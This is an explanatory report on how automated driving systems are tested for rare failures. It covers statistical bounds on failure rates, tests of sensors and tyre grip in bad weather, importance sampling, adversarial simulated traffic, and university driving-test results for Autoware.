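A clean record limits how high the failure rate could plausibly be, but doesn't show that it is zero. Statisticians often set the limit at the rate that would give a clean record 5% of the time. If failures in the rain occur independently at a rate of r per kilometre, the chance of none in 10,000 km is e^(−10,000r). This equals 5% when r is about 3 per 10,000 km, which is the 95% upper bound.

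For the pedestrian, let p be the chance of failure per encounter. The chance of ten successes in a row is (1 − p)^10, which equals 5% when p is about 26%. A system that fails in one of every four such encounters would therefore still have a better than 1 in 20 chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

The BMW framework gives a best estimate rather than an upper bound. For a sensor with no misses in 1,000 pedestrian encounters, it estimates a miss rate of 1 in 1,002. It first treats every failure probability as equally likely, then updates on the evidence, which amounts to adding one failure and one success to the count. For ten encounters, the same method gives 1 in 12, or about 8%. Anyone who quotes such a figure should say whether it is an estimate or an upper bound, because here the bound is three times the estimate.

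The rain calculation also slightly overstates the evidence, because it counts each kilometre as independent. A hundred cars in one storm provide less evidence than a few cars in many storms.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) makes the best-known argument from this arithmetic. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. Miles driven before a software change may no longer count. The argument covers all driving together, and the problem is worse for a developer who wants separate results for rain and for pedestrians, because each result can use only part of the mileage.

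Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, found that rare outcomes are hard to measure even in simulation. They considered a situation that occurs on most journeys, with an acceptable rate of 1 severe outcome in 10 million tests. Showing that a system meets this limit would take about 30 million tests without a severe outcome. Ten million would not be enough, because a system exactly at the limit has a 37% chance of completing that many without one.

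Rarer situations need fewer tests. Myers and Saigol set the acceptable failure rate per test by dividing the tolerable number of events per hour by the exposure, or how often the situation arises per hour. If one event per 10 million hours is tolerable and the situation arises once every 1,000 hours, the system may fail 1 test in 10,000, which about 30,000 tests without a failure can demonstrate. An error in the exposure therefore makes the acceptable failure rate wrong by the same factor. The rate also depends on how a developer divides up situations. Because the limit on events per hour applies to each type of scenario separately, splitting one type into ten equally common ones would allow ten times as many failures per test in each.

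Developers can also reduce the evidence they need by testing components separately. In the BMW framework's example, three sensors are each tested on 1,000 pedestrians and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them, and the car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian. If the sensors fail independently, the estimated chance that the car does not brake is about 1 in 90,000. Reaching a similar estimate by testing the whole car would take around 100,000 successful stops. This reduction depends on the sensors failing independently, which is a strong assumption in heavy rain, when a camera and a lidar may both get worse at once.

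### Moving to a rainier city

Now suppose the fleet moves to a city where 10% of the distance is driven in heavy rain. Its record in rain is the same when it arrives, but a rate of 3 failures per 10,000 km of rain now means up to 30 failures per million km of all driving, compared with up to 3 in the old city.

The fleet also gathers evidence faster. After a million kilometres in the new city, it has driven 100,000 km in heavy rain, which would have taken 10 million km at home. The number of pedestrians stepping out may not have changed.

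| A million kilometres without a failure | Relevant exposure | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All driving | 1,000,000 km | 3 per million km |
| Heavy rain, first city | 10,000 km | 3 per 10,000 km |
| Heavy rain, rainier city | 100,000 km | 3 per 100,000 km |
| Pedestrian steps out, either city | 10 encounters | 26% per encounter |
| Pedestrian steps out ten times as often | 100 encounters | 3% per encounter |

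Travel helps more with rare conditions than with rare behaviour, because a company can use climate records and forecasts to find where and when the conditions occur. It can send cars to a wet city in its wet season, but it can't predict which pedestrian is about to step out from behind a van. If the rate of such encounters stays at one per 100,000 km, pooling both cities gives twenty of them and a bound of about 14%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 encounters, or roughly 30 million km.

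This contrast is weaker where driving customs differ. In some cities people routinely cross between moving cars, and a developer might meet a hundred of them over the same distance in which it used to meet ten. A team can also drive near schools at closing time or near bars at midnight.

But pedestrians who cross that way every day may watch the traffic and keep a steady pace, unlike someone who steps out absent-mindedly in a quieter city. The encounters are more frequent partly because the behaviour is different. A low failure rate with the first group would therefore be weak evidence about the second. The problem is milder for rain. Test results in drizzle reveal little about performance in a cloudburst, but testers can use a rain gauge to check whether two storms are alike.

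### Behaviour that is missing from the recordings

Developers have no recorded examples of some behaviours. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, tried to estimate the probability of near-crashes that seldom or never appear in the data. Their data were 74,449 cut-ins recorded by instrumented cars in a University of Michigan project.

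In one model, a driver who cuts in cares about the gap to the car behind, the time left before a collision and making progress. Every possible action has a usefulness u between −1 and 1 for each of these goals, and a number λ sets how strongly the driver favours useful actions. The probability density of an action is λe^(λ(1+u)) / (e^(2λ) − 1). When λ is 2, the best action is about 55 times as likely as the worst. When λ is 0, the driver acts at random, and when it is negative, the driver prefers less useful actions. Economists call this imperfect decision-making bounded rationality.

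The signs of the three λ values give eight types of driver. One type cuts in fast and close, with a short time to collision. Sarkar and Czarnecki fitted a blend of these types to 80% of the recorded cut-ins and compared the result with the other 20%. The modelled and recorded distributions matched well, with correlations of 0.92 for time to collision and 0.98 for the gap. Because the model is a formula, it also gives a probability to combinations of speed and gap that nobody recorded.

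Researchers ran simulations to estimate how often a cut-in would lead to a near-crash, which they defined as a gap of 1 cm or less with the car behind still moving. Ordinary random sampling produced a near-crash in only about 0.056% of runs, so a precise estimate would have needed a huge number of runs. They therefore simulated reckless drivers, which raised the share to about 3.4%, and gave each near-crash less weight according to how unlikely it was in ordinary driving. This technique is called importance sampling.

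The estimate depends on behaviour that the data do not cover. Most recorded cut-ins are ordinary, so a good fit mainly shows that the formula describes ordinary drivers. Applying it to reckless drivers means assuming that they weigh up the same three things, but badly. This assumption fails for drivers who have fallen asleep or have not seen the other car, because they are not weighing up anything.

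The near-crash figure also depends on how the car behind responds, which Sarkar and Czarnecki simulated with a standard car-following model. In the formula for expected failures, they estimated p(b|e) multiplied by F for that simulated car. A developer could reuse their model of cut-ins but would have to rerun the simulations with its own driving system.

Many researchers who search for dangerous scenarios don't try to estimate how often those scenarios occur. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviews 86 papers from 2017 to 2020. The largest group, 45 studies, searched through ranges of values that stay fixed during a scenario, such as initial speed or weather. Only 9 of the 45 used realistic distributions for those values. Zhang and colleagues classified the rest, including studies that named no distribution, as using uniform distributions,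 in which every value is equally likely.

A uniform search can find a real fault but cannot show how rare it is, because the share of tests that fail is not the failure rate in real driving. If a researcher tests gaps spread evenly between 0 and 50 metres and the system fails whenever the gap is under 5 metres, 10% of the tests fail. But if only 1 in 1,000 drivers who cut in leaves a gap that small, the system fails in 0.1% of real cut-ins. The other 36 studies therefore give no basis for calling the scenarios they found rare, except in the sense that their searches seldom found them.

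Giving each value its own realistic distribution may not be enough either. Drivers tend to leave larger gaps at higher speeds, so a search that draws speed and gap independently will produce too many fast, close cut-ins. Zhang and colleagues found that some studies modelled such links and others assumed independence. None of the 86 papers they reviewed explicitly defined the ODD, so it is unclear what driving any frequency would refer to.

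## Which failures do tests of rare weather, light and road layout find?

A cloudburst can interfere with an automated car's sensors or leave its tyres with too little grip. At an unusual junction, the car may choose a bad path even if it detects the layout perfectly and has plenty of grip, because its planner learned from roads of other shapes.

### What rain, fog and glare do to sensors

A camera loses contrast in fog because light from an object fades on its way to the lens, while water droplets scatter other light into the picture. JAMA uses a standard formula for the share of contrast that remains at a distance d:

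C = e^(−σd)

Here σ is the rate at which the fog weakens light. Visibility, the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left, is about 3/σ. With a visibility of 50 m, a car keeps about 55% of its contrast at 10 m, 22% at 25 m and 5% at 50 m. To make the test harder, JAMA gives the object the same colour as its background, such as grey on asphalt or white on snow. Spray from a truck has a similar effect on only part of the picture.

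Glare can make a vehicle disappear from a camera image, because any part of the scene that is too bright for the sensor turns plain white. A camera sets its exposure from the average brightness of the previous frame, so a sudden change in light, such as when leaving a tunnel, can leave the next frame badly exposed. The camera usually corrects the exposure one frame later, but a very strong light, such as a low sun, can keep part of the image white.

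Heavy rain can make a lidar report scattered false points close to the sensor and miss the car behind them. Lidar sends out pulses of infrared light and times the echoes, recording a point only when an echo is strong enough. Raindrops can weaken the car's echo below that threshold and send back small echoes of their own that exceed it. Echoes from nearby drops are relatively strong because the received power falls with the square of the distance. Other things being equal, an echo from 5 m away is 100 times as strong as one from 50 m away.

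The sun affects lidar too, because sunlight includes the infrared wavelengths that lidar uses. Strong sunlight can overload the detector or mask a weak echo. Black cars are harder to detect in these conditions because they reflect little light.

Most of these conditions affect radar less. It uses radio waves a few millimetres long, which pass through fog with little loss. JAMA rates the effect on radar as small for dense fog and medium for heavy rain, but rates both as large for lidar. It lists no effect of the sun on radar. Radar is more sensitive to the road surface. Waves that travel straight to a car and waves that bounce off the road can cancel each other out at certain distances, making the car's echo fade. A puddle changes how strongly the road reflects the waves.

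These differences are a reason to fit several kinds of sensor, and they affect what a test can find. JAMA judges the whole system, including the software that combines the sensor data. The system must avoid collisions at least as well as a modelled human driver who is competent, careful and attentive. A car whose camera is blinded by low sun can therefore pass if its radar and lidar make up for it. That rule is sensible for approving a vehicle, but a developer who looks only at the overall result could overlook the camera's failure until another sensor fails too.

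JAMA uses legal limits and weather statistics to decide how severe the conditions should be. One example is a visibility of 50 m, below which authorities close the road. Testers take the likely range of rainfall, brightness and sun height from environmental data. They then add the disturbance to a simple traffic movement, such as a car ahead braking or changing lane. They test two disturbances of one sensor together only when one could make the other worse.

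For debris on the road, JAMA tests lidar with a car tyre, although car parts are not the most common debris. A Japanese motorway operator counted 8,900 fallen car parts and 25,400 pieces of plastic, sheeting and cloth. But a car can drive over a blanket with little harm, while some car parts are hard and more than 15 cm high.

### When can the car still keep its grip?

JAMA measures how close a vehicle is to losing grip by its adhesion utilisation rate, which is the force the tyres have to provide as a percentage of the most they could provide on that surface. JAMA counts a rate of up to 30% as normal driving and 30% to 75% as emergency avoidance. Above 75%, systems such as anti-lock brakes start to intervene, and above 100% the tyres slide.

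The 75% mark separates preventable from unpreventable loss of control. At or below it, the ADS must stay in its lane and keep driving stably. Above it, JAMA accepts that a collision may happen but still requires the ADS to slow down and limit the harm.

A tester starts with the forces that the road itself demands. On a bend, the share of the car's weight that the tyres must provide as sideways grip is:

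f = V² / (127R) − i

V is the speed in km/h, R is the radius of the bend in metres, and i is the sideways slope of the road. For a motorway bend with a radius of 463 m and a slope of 6%, taken at 100 km/h, f is 0.11, so the tyres must provide a sideways acceleration of 0.11 G, where 1 G is the acceleration due to gravity.

The tester then works out how much grip is available. On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.75, the 75% boundary is at 0.56 G, which leaves 0.45 G for anything else that happens on the bend. On a very slippery wet road, only 0.12 G is left. The table also covers ice and gives the distance needed to stop on a straight, level road without crossing the boundary, ignoring reaction time.

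| Surface | Friction coefficient | Grip at the 75% boundary | Margin left on the bend | Distance to stop from 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.75 | 0.56 G | 0.45 G | 70 m |
| Very slippery when wet | 0.30 | 0.23 G | 0.12 G | 175 m |
| Ice | 0.10 | 0.08 G | None | 524 m |

Taking the same bend at the same speed uses 15% of the available grip on the dry road and 37% on the wet one. In the wet, the car is therefore outside the range for normal driving before anything has gone wrong. If a van cuts in, a planner that uses dry-road braking figures will calculate a stopping distance less than half the real one.

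JAMA asks testers to combine disturbances, because a car can meet rain, a bend and a crosswind at once. On motorways with a design speed of 100 km/h, the ADS must drive stably with a friction coefficient as low as 0.3, on bends as tight as the road regulations allow, and in crosswinds below 10 m/s. On ordinary roads, where speeds are lower, the wind limit is about 20 m/s. If a vehicle becomes unstable in milder conditions, such as a crosswind of 5 m/s, the manufacturer must exclude those conditions from the ODD.

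The friction limit is demanding. Wet roads have friction coefficients from 0.3 to 0.9, and JAMA cites experiments that found about 0.6 in rain. At 0.6, the margin on the bend is 0.34 G, almost three times the margin at 0.3. A team that wets an ordinary test track may therefore get a good result but learn little about performance on the worst roads in its ODD.

"Heavy rain" also means different things in tests of grip and tests of sensing. JAMA expects tyres to stay in contact with the road at 100 km/h in up to about 20 mm of rain per hour. Its lidar tests use measurements of artificial rain falling at 50 mm per hour. A car could pass the grip test at 20 mm per hour and still have an untested sensor problem at 40 mm per hour.

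Whether a scenario counts as unpreventable depends on when it begins. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, a car that enters the bend at 100 km/h is over the boundary, but it would have been just within the boundary if it had slowed to 89 km/h beforehand. A test that starts with the car already on the ice can show only how well the ADS limits the harm. The test has to start earlier to show whether the ADS should have recognised the ice and slowed down.

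The limits also assume that authorities maintain the roads and close them in extreme weather. They leave out flooding, so they would not cover the kind of hazard that led to Waymo's flood recall.

### Roads that the planner has not learned

Many planners learn by imitating recorded human driving. If most of the recordings come from right-angled junctions, training does little to correct absurd behaviour at a roundabout. The planner will still produce a path there, and may give that path a high score.

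In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) built a set of unfamiliar scenes in the CARLA simulator, including roundabouts, hills and unusual turns. Their method trains several planners on the same data. The planners tend to give a path similar scores on familiar roads and different scores on unfamiliar ones, so a large difference can serve as a warning. The most cautious version of the method takes each path's lowest score from any planner and picks the path for which that score is highest. This helped the car to recover in some of the new scenes. When the scores differed too much, a variant of the method requested guidance from a human expert and learned from it.

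The method can fail when planners learned from the same recordings, because they can share a mistake and agree on a bad path.

*Shifts* (Malinin, Band and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset that includes driving recorded on real roads in several cities by the Russian company Yandex. Models trained on dry-weather driving in Moscow had to predict how vehicles would move in other cities and in rain or snow. The models received a map and the positions and speeds of road users, but no camera images, so precipitation could affect them mainly through changes in how people drove or errors in the recorded positions. The dataset is a good test of predictions in unfamiliar places, but it cannot show whether a camera would have seen the other vehicles.

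Neither study fully separates road layout from other differences between places. A new city has different junctions and driving habits, and its streets look different to a camera. If a model does worse there, a developer still has to find out which difference caused it.

### Changing the conditions while keeping the traffic

Ideally, a tester would run the same scenario twice and change only the weather. In the formula for expected failures, this changes e and holds b fixed, so any change in F comes from the weather.

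Simulators make such comparisons possible for end-to-end models, which turn sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking commands. These models need closed-loop tests because small errors can build up. If fog hides a lane marking and the car drifts to one side, its camera sees the next stretch of road from a position that may be rare in the training data. Replaying a recording can't test this because the recorded images don't change when the model steers differently.

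*Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (2026) reports closed-loop tests of the driving model CILRS in heavy fog and in night-time glare, in a town from its training and in one it had never seen. CILRS had learned in CARLA from ordinary colour images, and it chose the steering, throttle and brake ten times a second. In each setting, the researchers compared the model on its own with the same model receiving images from FusionProxy, a module that adds thermal information. They measured the share of successful drives and the number of collisions and lane violations per route.

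FusionProxy improved safety in all four combinations of town and condition. The researchers did not retrain the driving model, so the improvement came from the better images it received. This suggests that poor sensing caused at least some of the model's failures in fog and glare.

The comparison was not designed to show how much the fog itself harmed the driving, since all four settings had either fog or glare. Adding clear weather in both towns would separate the effect of the weather from the effect of the unfamiliar roads. The results also depend on how well the simulation represents thermal images, and the researchers list testing with real, calibrated thermal sensors as a next step.

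Simulated traffic can also be unrealistic. *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by recreating real city junctions, and the traffic recorded there, in the CARLA simulator. Testers can then run end-to-end models among realistic road users in different weather and at different times of day. For example, they could run the same recorded rush hour in sunshine and again in fog.

Keeping the traffic identical makes the fog test less realistic, however. Real drivers slow down and leave larger gaps in fog, whereas traffic copied from a sunny day would keep driving at full speed. The comparison therefore shows how fog affects the tested system, but not how often the system would fail in real fog.

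### RoboTron-Sim and scenes that are hard to drive

*RoboTron-Sim* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) separates difficult weather and light from rare events. It divides common driving into easy-to-drive scenes, such as staying in lane by day, and hard-to-drive ones, such as driving at night or in fog or heavy rain. Its long-tail category contains 13 kinds of rare event, including pedestrians who step into the road and cars that suddenly cut in.

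This division separates difficulty from rarity. Night driving, for example, is common but hard for a camera. The division doesn't exactly match the one between conditions and behaviour, because the long-tail category includes roadworks, which are part of the road layout, and the hard-to-drive results include turns by the ego vehicle in any weather.

Xiao and colleagues trained their model on 28,130 real samples from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city driving, and 47,553 samples simulated in CARLA. Night-time scenes made up 12% of the real samples and 41% of the simulated ones. Rain scenes made up 20% of the real samples and 52% of the simulated ones. They also trained the model with a different simulated set that had the same mix of scenes as nuScenes.

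The test was open-loop, meaning the model planned a path for the next three seconds but its plan changed nothing in the recording. The table gives the average distance in metres between the planned path and the human driver's. VAD is an older end-to-end model that the researchers trained for comparison.

| Test scenes | VAD, real data | VAD, with hard cases | RoboTron-Sim, real data | RoboTron-Sim, with ordinary mix | RoboTron-Sim, with hard cases |
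|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Night | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Sunny | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Rainy | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 0.56 |

With real data alone, the RoboTron-Sim model's error was about 80% larger in rain than in sunshine, while VAD's was 6% larger. Both models faced the same recorded scenes, so the traffic cannot explain the difference. The effect of rain depends heavily on the system, and the same may be true of other conditions.

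The simulated hard cases halved the RoboTron-Sim model's error in rain, from 1.15 m to 0.56 m, the same as in sunshine. The ordinary simulated mix reduced it only to 0.99 m. At night, the ordinary mix gave about two-thirds of the improvement that the hard cases gave. The share of planned night-time paths that led to a collision fell from 2.71% to 1.56% with the hard cases.

The simulated rain may not account for the whole improvement in rain. The hard-case set also had many more turns than the real data and added the 13 kinds of rare event, and any of these differences could have helped in wet scenes. Isolating the effect of the rain would require a simulated set that differed only in its weather.

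The difference between wet and dry scenes is also hard to interpret, because they came from different drives, and the rainy ones may have had more congestion or fewer pedestrians. A planner that brakes earlier than the human did scores worse on the distance measure, even if its plan is safer.

### What artificial weather leaves out

The easiest way to test a detector in bad weather is to add blur, haze or streaks of rain to ordinary images. Every object stays in the same place, so the tester knows what the detector should find. These tests can reveal that a detector is sensitive to poor images. But applying the same filter to the whole picture imitates fog poorly, because real fog hides distant objects much more than near ones. To imitate it properly, the tester needs to know the distance to everything in the picture. Altered images also don't show how weather affects the lidar, radar and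 tyres, unless the tester models those separately.

In a simulator, testers know the distances and can run closed-loop tests, but the simulator reproduces only the effects that someone has programmed. According to CARLA's documentation, changing the weather affects what its cameras record but not the physics. A car in simulated heavy rain therefore brakes as well as on a dry road unless the tester also lowers the friction. Without that change, passing the test doesn't show whether the system leaves enough room to stop in the wet.

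JAMA recommends checking a simulated sensor against a real one in clear conditions before adding a disturbance such as rain. Otherwise, an engineer who finds a mismatch in the rain can't tell whether the simulated rain or the underlying sensor model is wrong. In clear conditions, JAMA's provisional limits are a 20% error in the brightness of a simulated car in the camera image and a 5% error in the measured distance to it. Several of the camera checks use a car only 10 or 30 m ahead, with both vehicles stopped or moving at 10 km/h or less, so passing them is weak evidence that the simulation is accurate for a car 100 m away at motorway speed.

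The checks with a disturbance test whether a simulation reproduces the sensor's failure. In one radar test, a motorcycle stands near a large truck, and the truck's strong echo hides the motorcycle's weak one. The motorcycle should disappear from the simulated radar too. If it stays visible, systems that fail on the road would pass in simulation, however realistic the simulated images look.

Recordings of real bad weather show how people drive in a storm and include effects that nobody thought to program, such as dirty spray on a lens or a wiper crossing the view. They lack a matching dry version, because the same vehicles never return in the same positions on a sunny day. They may also include few of the worst storms if the company kept its cars off the road during them. A recording also cannot show what would have happened if the car had braked too late.

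A developer can compare results across the methods. If the system misses pedestrians at similar distances in altered images, simulated fog and recorded fog, the fault is probably real. If it misses them only in the simulator, the simulated fog may be the cause.

### What ordinary traffic hides

All of these methods can find a system that fails to detect an ordinary car in fog or to stop for it on a wet road. They are poor at finding a system that wrongly predicts what an unusual driver will do. If every van in the test signals and merges into a long gap, a planner that always predicts this behaviour will be correct in any weather.

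A recording can hide this weakness even when it includes an unusual driver, because that driver cannot react to the ego vehicle. Xiao and colleagues broke their scores down by light, weather and turning, and used individual scenes to show rare behaviour. In one scene, an oncoming car crossed into the ego vehicle's lane. Their model planned to stop, while the comparison model planned to keep going. Average scores for night and rain could have hidden that difference.

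*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested VAD and another end-to-end model, UniAD, in a closed loop, once with steady traffic and once with surrounding vehicles set up to create dangerous situations. Both models could drive well in the steady traffic, but they did notably worse in the dangerous situations. A test that changed only the weather and kept the steady traffic would not have exposed those mistakes.

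## Which failures do tests of unusual behaviour by other road users find?

Tests of unusual behaviour by drivers, cyclists and pedestrians mostly find faults in prediction and planning. A car may detect a van perfectly and still predict that it will stay in its lane, or brake too gently when the van moves out of it. These tests are harder to build than weather tests, because a road user replayed from a recording can't react to what the tested car does.

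Suppose a recording contains a car following 20 m behind the ego vehicle at the same speed. A developer replays the recording with new software, which slows the ego vehicle by 5 m/s to let a van merge. The car behind still moves exactly as recorded, so it closes the gap in four seconds and hits the ego vehicle. A real driver would almost certainly have braked, so this crash is not evidence against the new software.

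A replay can also hide a fault, because the replayed drivers don't react to the new software. If the software leaves long gaps, real drivers may start cutting into them.

A tester can give each agent a script instead of replaying a recording. A scripted van might change lanes at a fixed speed whatever the ego vehicle does. That is good enough for an emergency lasting a second or two, when a real driver would have little time to respond either. A longer test needs agents that run on a driver model and react continuously. But Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* that the standard models of how people follow cars and change lanes describe traffic without crashes. The tester therefore has to add rash or inattentive behaviour, and needs to know how often it occurs to estimate a crash rate.

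### Making dangerous drives more common

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, tested complete driving systems in simulated motorway traffic. They used importance sampling, the technique that Sarkar and Czarnecki applied to cut-ins. Their method has five steps:

1. They model ordinary traffic. They trained several neural networks to imitate drivers recorded on Interstate 80 in California, and used the differences between the networks to represent differences between drivers. Together with a range of starting positions and speeds, this gives a base distribution, P₀, which is the reference distribution for the test.
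2. They score each simulated drive X with a safety measure, f(X), which is the shortest time to collision at any moment of the drive. Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to meet if both kept their current speed and direction, so a low score means danger.
3. They choose a threshold, γ, and define the quantity they want to estimate as p = P₀(f(X) ≤ γ), the probability that a drive in ordinary traffic scores at or below the threshold.
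4. They find a more dangerous distribution, P_θ. The computer simulates a batch of drives, picks out the most dangerous 1%, and shifts the distribution towards the drivers and starting positions that produced them. It repeats this for many rounds.
5. They sample drives from P_θ and give each dangerous one a weight that corrects for how much more often it occurs there than in ordinary traffic.

The estimate is:

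p ≈ (1/N) × Σ_i [p₀(X_i) / p_θ(X_i)] × 1[f(X_i) ≤ γ]

N is the number of drives, and p₀(X) and p_θ(X) are the probability densities of drive X in ordinary and dangerous traffic. The last term is 1 if the drive was dangerous and 0 if it wasn't.

Without the last two steps, a tester needs roughly 1/(pε²) drives to estimate p with a relative error of ε. If p is 1 in 100,000 and the tester wants an error of about 10%, that comes to 10 million drives.

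In an invented example, 1 in 1,000 merging drivers cuts in sharply, and the tested system fails in 1 in 50 of those cases and in no others. The true failure rate is therefore 2 per 100,000 merges. A tester simulates 10,000 merges from ordinary traffic, then another 10,000 in which half the drivers cut in sharply.

| | Ordinary traffic | Dangerous traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Merges simulated | 10,000 | 10,000 |
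| Sharp cut-ins | 10 | 5,000 |
| Expected failures | 0.2 | 100 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 |
| Expected estimate | 2 per 100,000 | 100 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 2 per 100,000 |

Both methods are right on average, but the first will usually produce no failures. It would need 5 million merges to produce 100.

The correction depends on knowing how often drivers cut in. If the true figure were 2 in 1,000, the real failure rate would be twice the estimate, and more simulation would not reveal the mistake. The estimate also depends on which behaviour is treated as dangerous. Ordinary merges have a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, in the second sample, so one unexpected failure in an ordinary merge would count about as much as 1,000 failures in sharp cut-ins.

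O'Kelly and colleagues simulated six vehicles on a 2 km stretch of the motorway and tested two driving systems. The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous drives as ordinary sampling. For one system and a threshold of 0.14 seconds, 100,000 ordinary drives included about two dangerous ones, which gave an estimate of 20 per million with a standard error of 14. The same number of drives from the dangerous distribution gave almost the same estimate, with a standard error of 9.

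This is a modest gain, especially since finding the dangerous distribution took 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations. For the other system, which steered by camera images, the search took only 20 rounds of 1,000 simulations, and the resulting distribution produced up to 18 times as many dangerous drives as ordinary sampling.

In the dangerous drives that the search found, other vehicles boxed in the ego vehicle, those behind it drove about 20% faster, and drivers changed lanes and braked hard more often. An engineer could rank these drives by their probability in ordinary traffic and work on the most likely ones first.

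The choice of f affects which failures the search finds. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the ego vehicle, so even a crash scores above zero. One crash scored 0.56 seconds, while a drive without a crash scored 0.23. Sideswipes tend to score lower than front or rear collisions because the side of a car is closer to its centre than the front or rear is. A low threshold therefore picks out many sideswipes, whether or not they are the most harmful crashes.

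### Training traffic to cause trouble

O'Kelly and colleagues chose the drivers and their positions before each drive began. Researchers at the University of Michigan instead let almost all traffic behave naturally and changed what one vehicle did at selected moments. A neural network learned when to intervene and which manoeuvre to use.

The curse of rarity makes it hard to train such a network by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and learns from rewards. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) kept only the training data from moments when a crash was possible within a short time, such as a second, and joined those moments together.

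The network first received a reward simply for causing crashes. It controlled the eight vehicles nearest the ego vehicle and could choose among 33 actions for each every tenth of a second. The method discarded 80.5% of the simulated drives entirely and 99.3% of all time steps. The network then learned to cause more crashes, while a network trained on all the data did not improve.

To measure how often crashes would happen, Feng and colleagues instead rewarded the network for making the weighted estimate less variable. This discourages tests of attacks so improbable in ordinary traffic that they hardly affect the estimate.

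On a simulated two-lane motorway, with 400 m of driving per test, estimating the crash rate to a set precision took 190 million tests with ordinary traffic. With the trained traffic, it took an average of 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. The trained traffic caused crashes in 3.21 of every 1,000 tests, roughly 20,000 times the rate in ordinary traffic, but the two estimates agreed after weighting. Across all their experiments, Feng and colleagues reported speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times.

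These figures are much larger than the 2 to 20 times that O'Kelly and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. O'Kelly and colleagues compared numbers of dangerous drives, while the Michigan researchers compared the number of tests needed for a given precision. The Michigan study also had more room for improvement because its crashes were rarer, occurring about once in 6 million tests, while the events in O'Kelly and colleagues' study occurred about once in 100,000 drives.

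The researchers also reused the trained traffic, unchanged, to test a second driving model and still needed about 1,000 times fewer tests than with ordinary traffic. A developer could therefore train the traffic once and use it to test several versions of its software, as long as the same behaviour remained dangerous for each version.

### A driving test with two parts

The Michigan group has since built its methods into an assessment that an outside organisation could run without access to a developer's code. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version.

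The first part resembles a driving test for people. It has 14 tasks, including responding to a cut-in, turning left across traffic and stopping for a pedestrian. Each task has 33 to 99 cases, which differ in details such as the starting gap and the other vehicle's speed. The tester runs every case three times, and one collision is enough to fail the task. In the cut-in cases, the other vehicle follows a scripted path at constant speed and does not react to the ego vehicle.

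The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, uses continuous traffic with agents that react. To make these agents crash for realistic reasons, the researchers gave each vehicle a small chance of ignoring one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. They tuned the frequency of these mistakes to match Michigan crash records. Simulated human drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records. Because of this tuning, the match is weaker evidence of realism than it looks.

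At each moment, the program rates every nearby vehicle's possible manoeuvres by multiplying the probability that a driver would make each one by the probability that it would cause a crash. It picks the vehicle with the highest total and makes its dangerous manoeuvres up to 3,000 times as likely. For example, a 1 in 100,000 chance of running a red light can become 3 in 100. A crash that follows from that increase counts as one three-thousandth of a crash.

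The group tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS, in a simulation of Mcity, the university's test track. It passed 6 of the 14 tasks in the 2025 assessment. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports October 2026 results in which it again passed 6 tasks, but not the same 6. The table shows half of the tasks. The 2025 figures are the share of cases with a collision in any run, while the 2026 figures are the share of individual runs with a collision.

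| Task | Collisions, 2025 | Collisions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle cuts in | 30% | 0% |
| Vehicle drifts in from the next lane, same direction | 15% | 0% |
| Ego vehicle turns left across traffic | 0% | 3% |
| Ego vehicle merges into a roundabout | 0% | 7% |
| Oncoming vehicle drifts into the lane | 100% | 71% |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crossing | 79% | 79% |
| Pedestrian uses a crossing | 0% | 0% |

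The two assessments used different sets of cut-ins, 46 in the first and 36 in the second, so the better cut-in result does not prove that the software improved. The pedestrian results are more consistent. Autoware stopped for everyone who used a crossing and hit most of those who stepped out elsewhere.

Two of the collisions in 2025 show how Autoware failed. In one, a car turned left across its path, and avoiding the car required braking at more than 4.3 m/s². Autoware began to brake within a second but never exceeded 3 m/s². In the other, a pedestrian stepped out 14.7 m ahead, a situation the researchers rated as low risk. Autoware did not brake until it was very close, and then only at up to 2.5 m/s².

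A system can also pass a test while driving poorly. When another vehicle cut in, Autoware overreacted in about four-fifths of the runs. Braking too hard could cause a rear-end collision, but the cut-in task has no car behind Autoware. When a vehicle drifted in from the next lane, Autoware avoided every collision, but in about half of the runs it left a margin that Liu and colleagues classed as aggressive.

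Autoware drove about 3,500 laps in the Driving Intelligence Test, and the researchers estimated its crash rate at 3.01 per 1,000 miles, or about one crash every 330 miles. That is about 1,000 times the human rate. The 2025 and 2026 papers report the same crash rate, number of laps and hours of computing, so they appear to describe the same experiment, not a replication.

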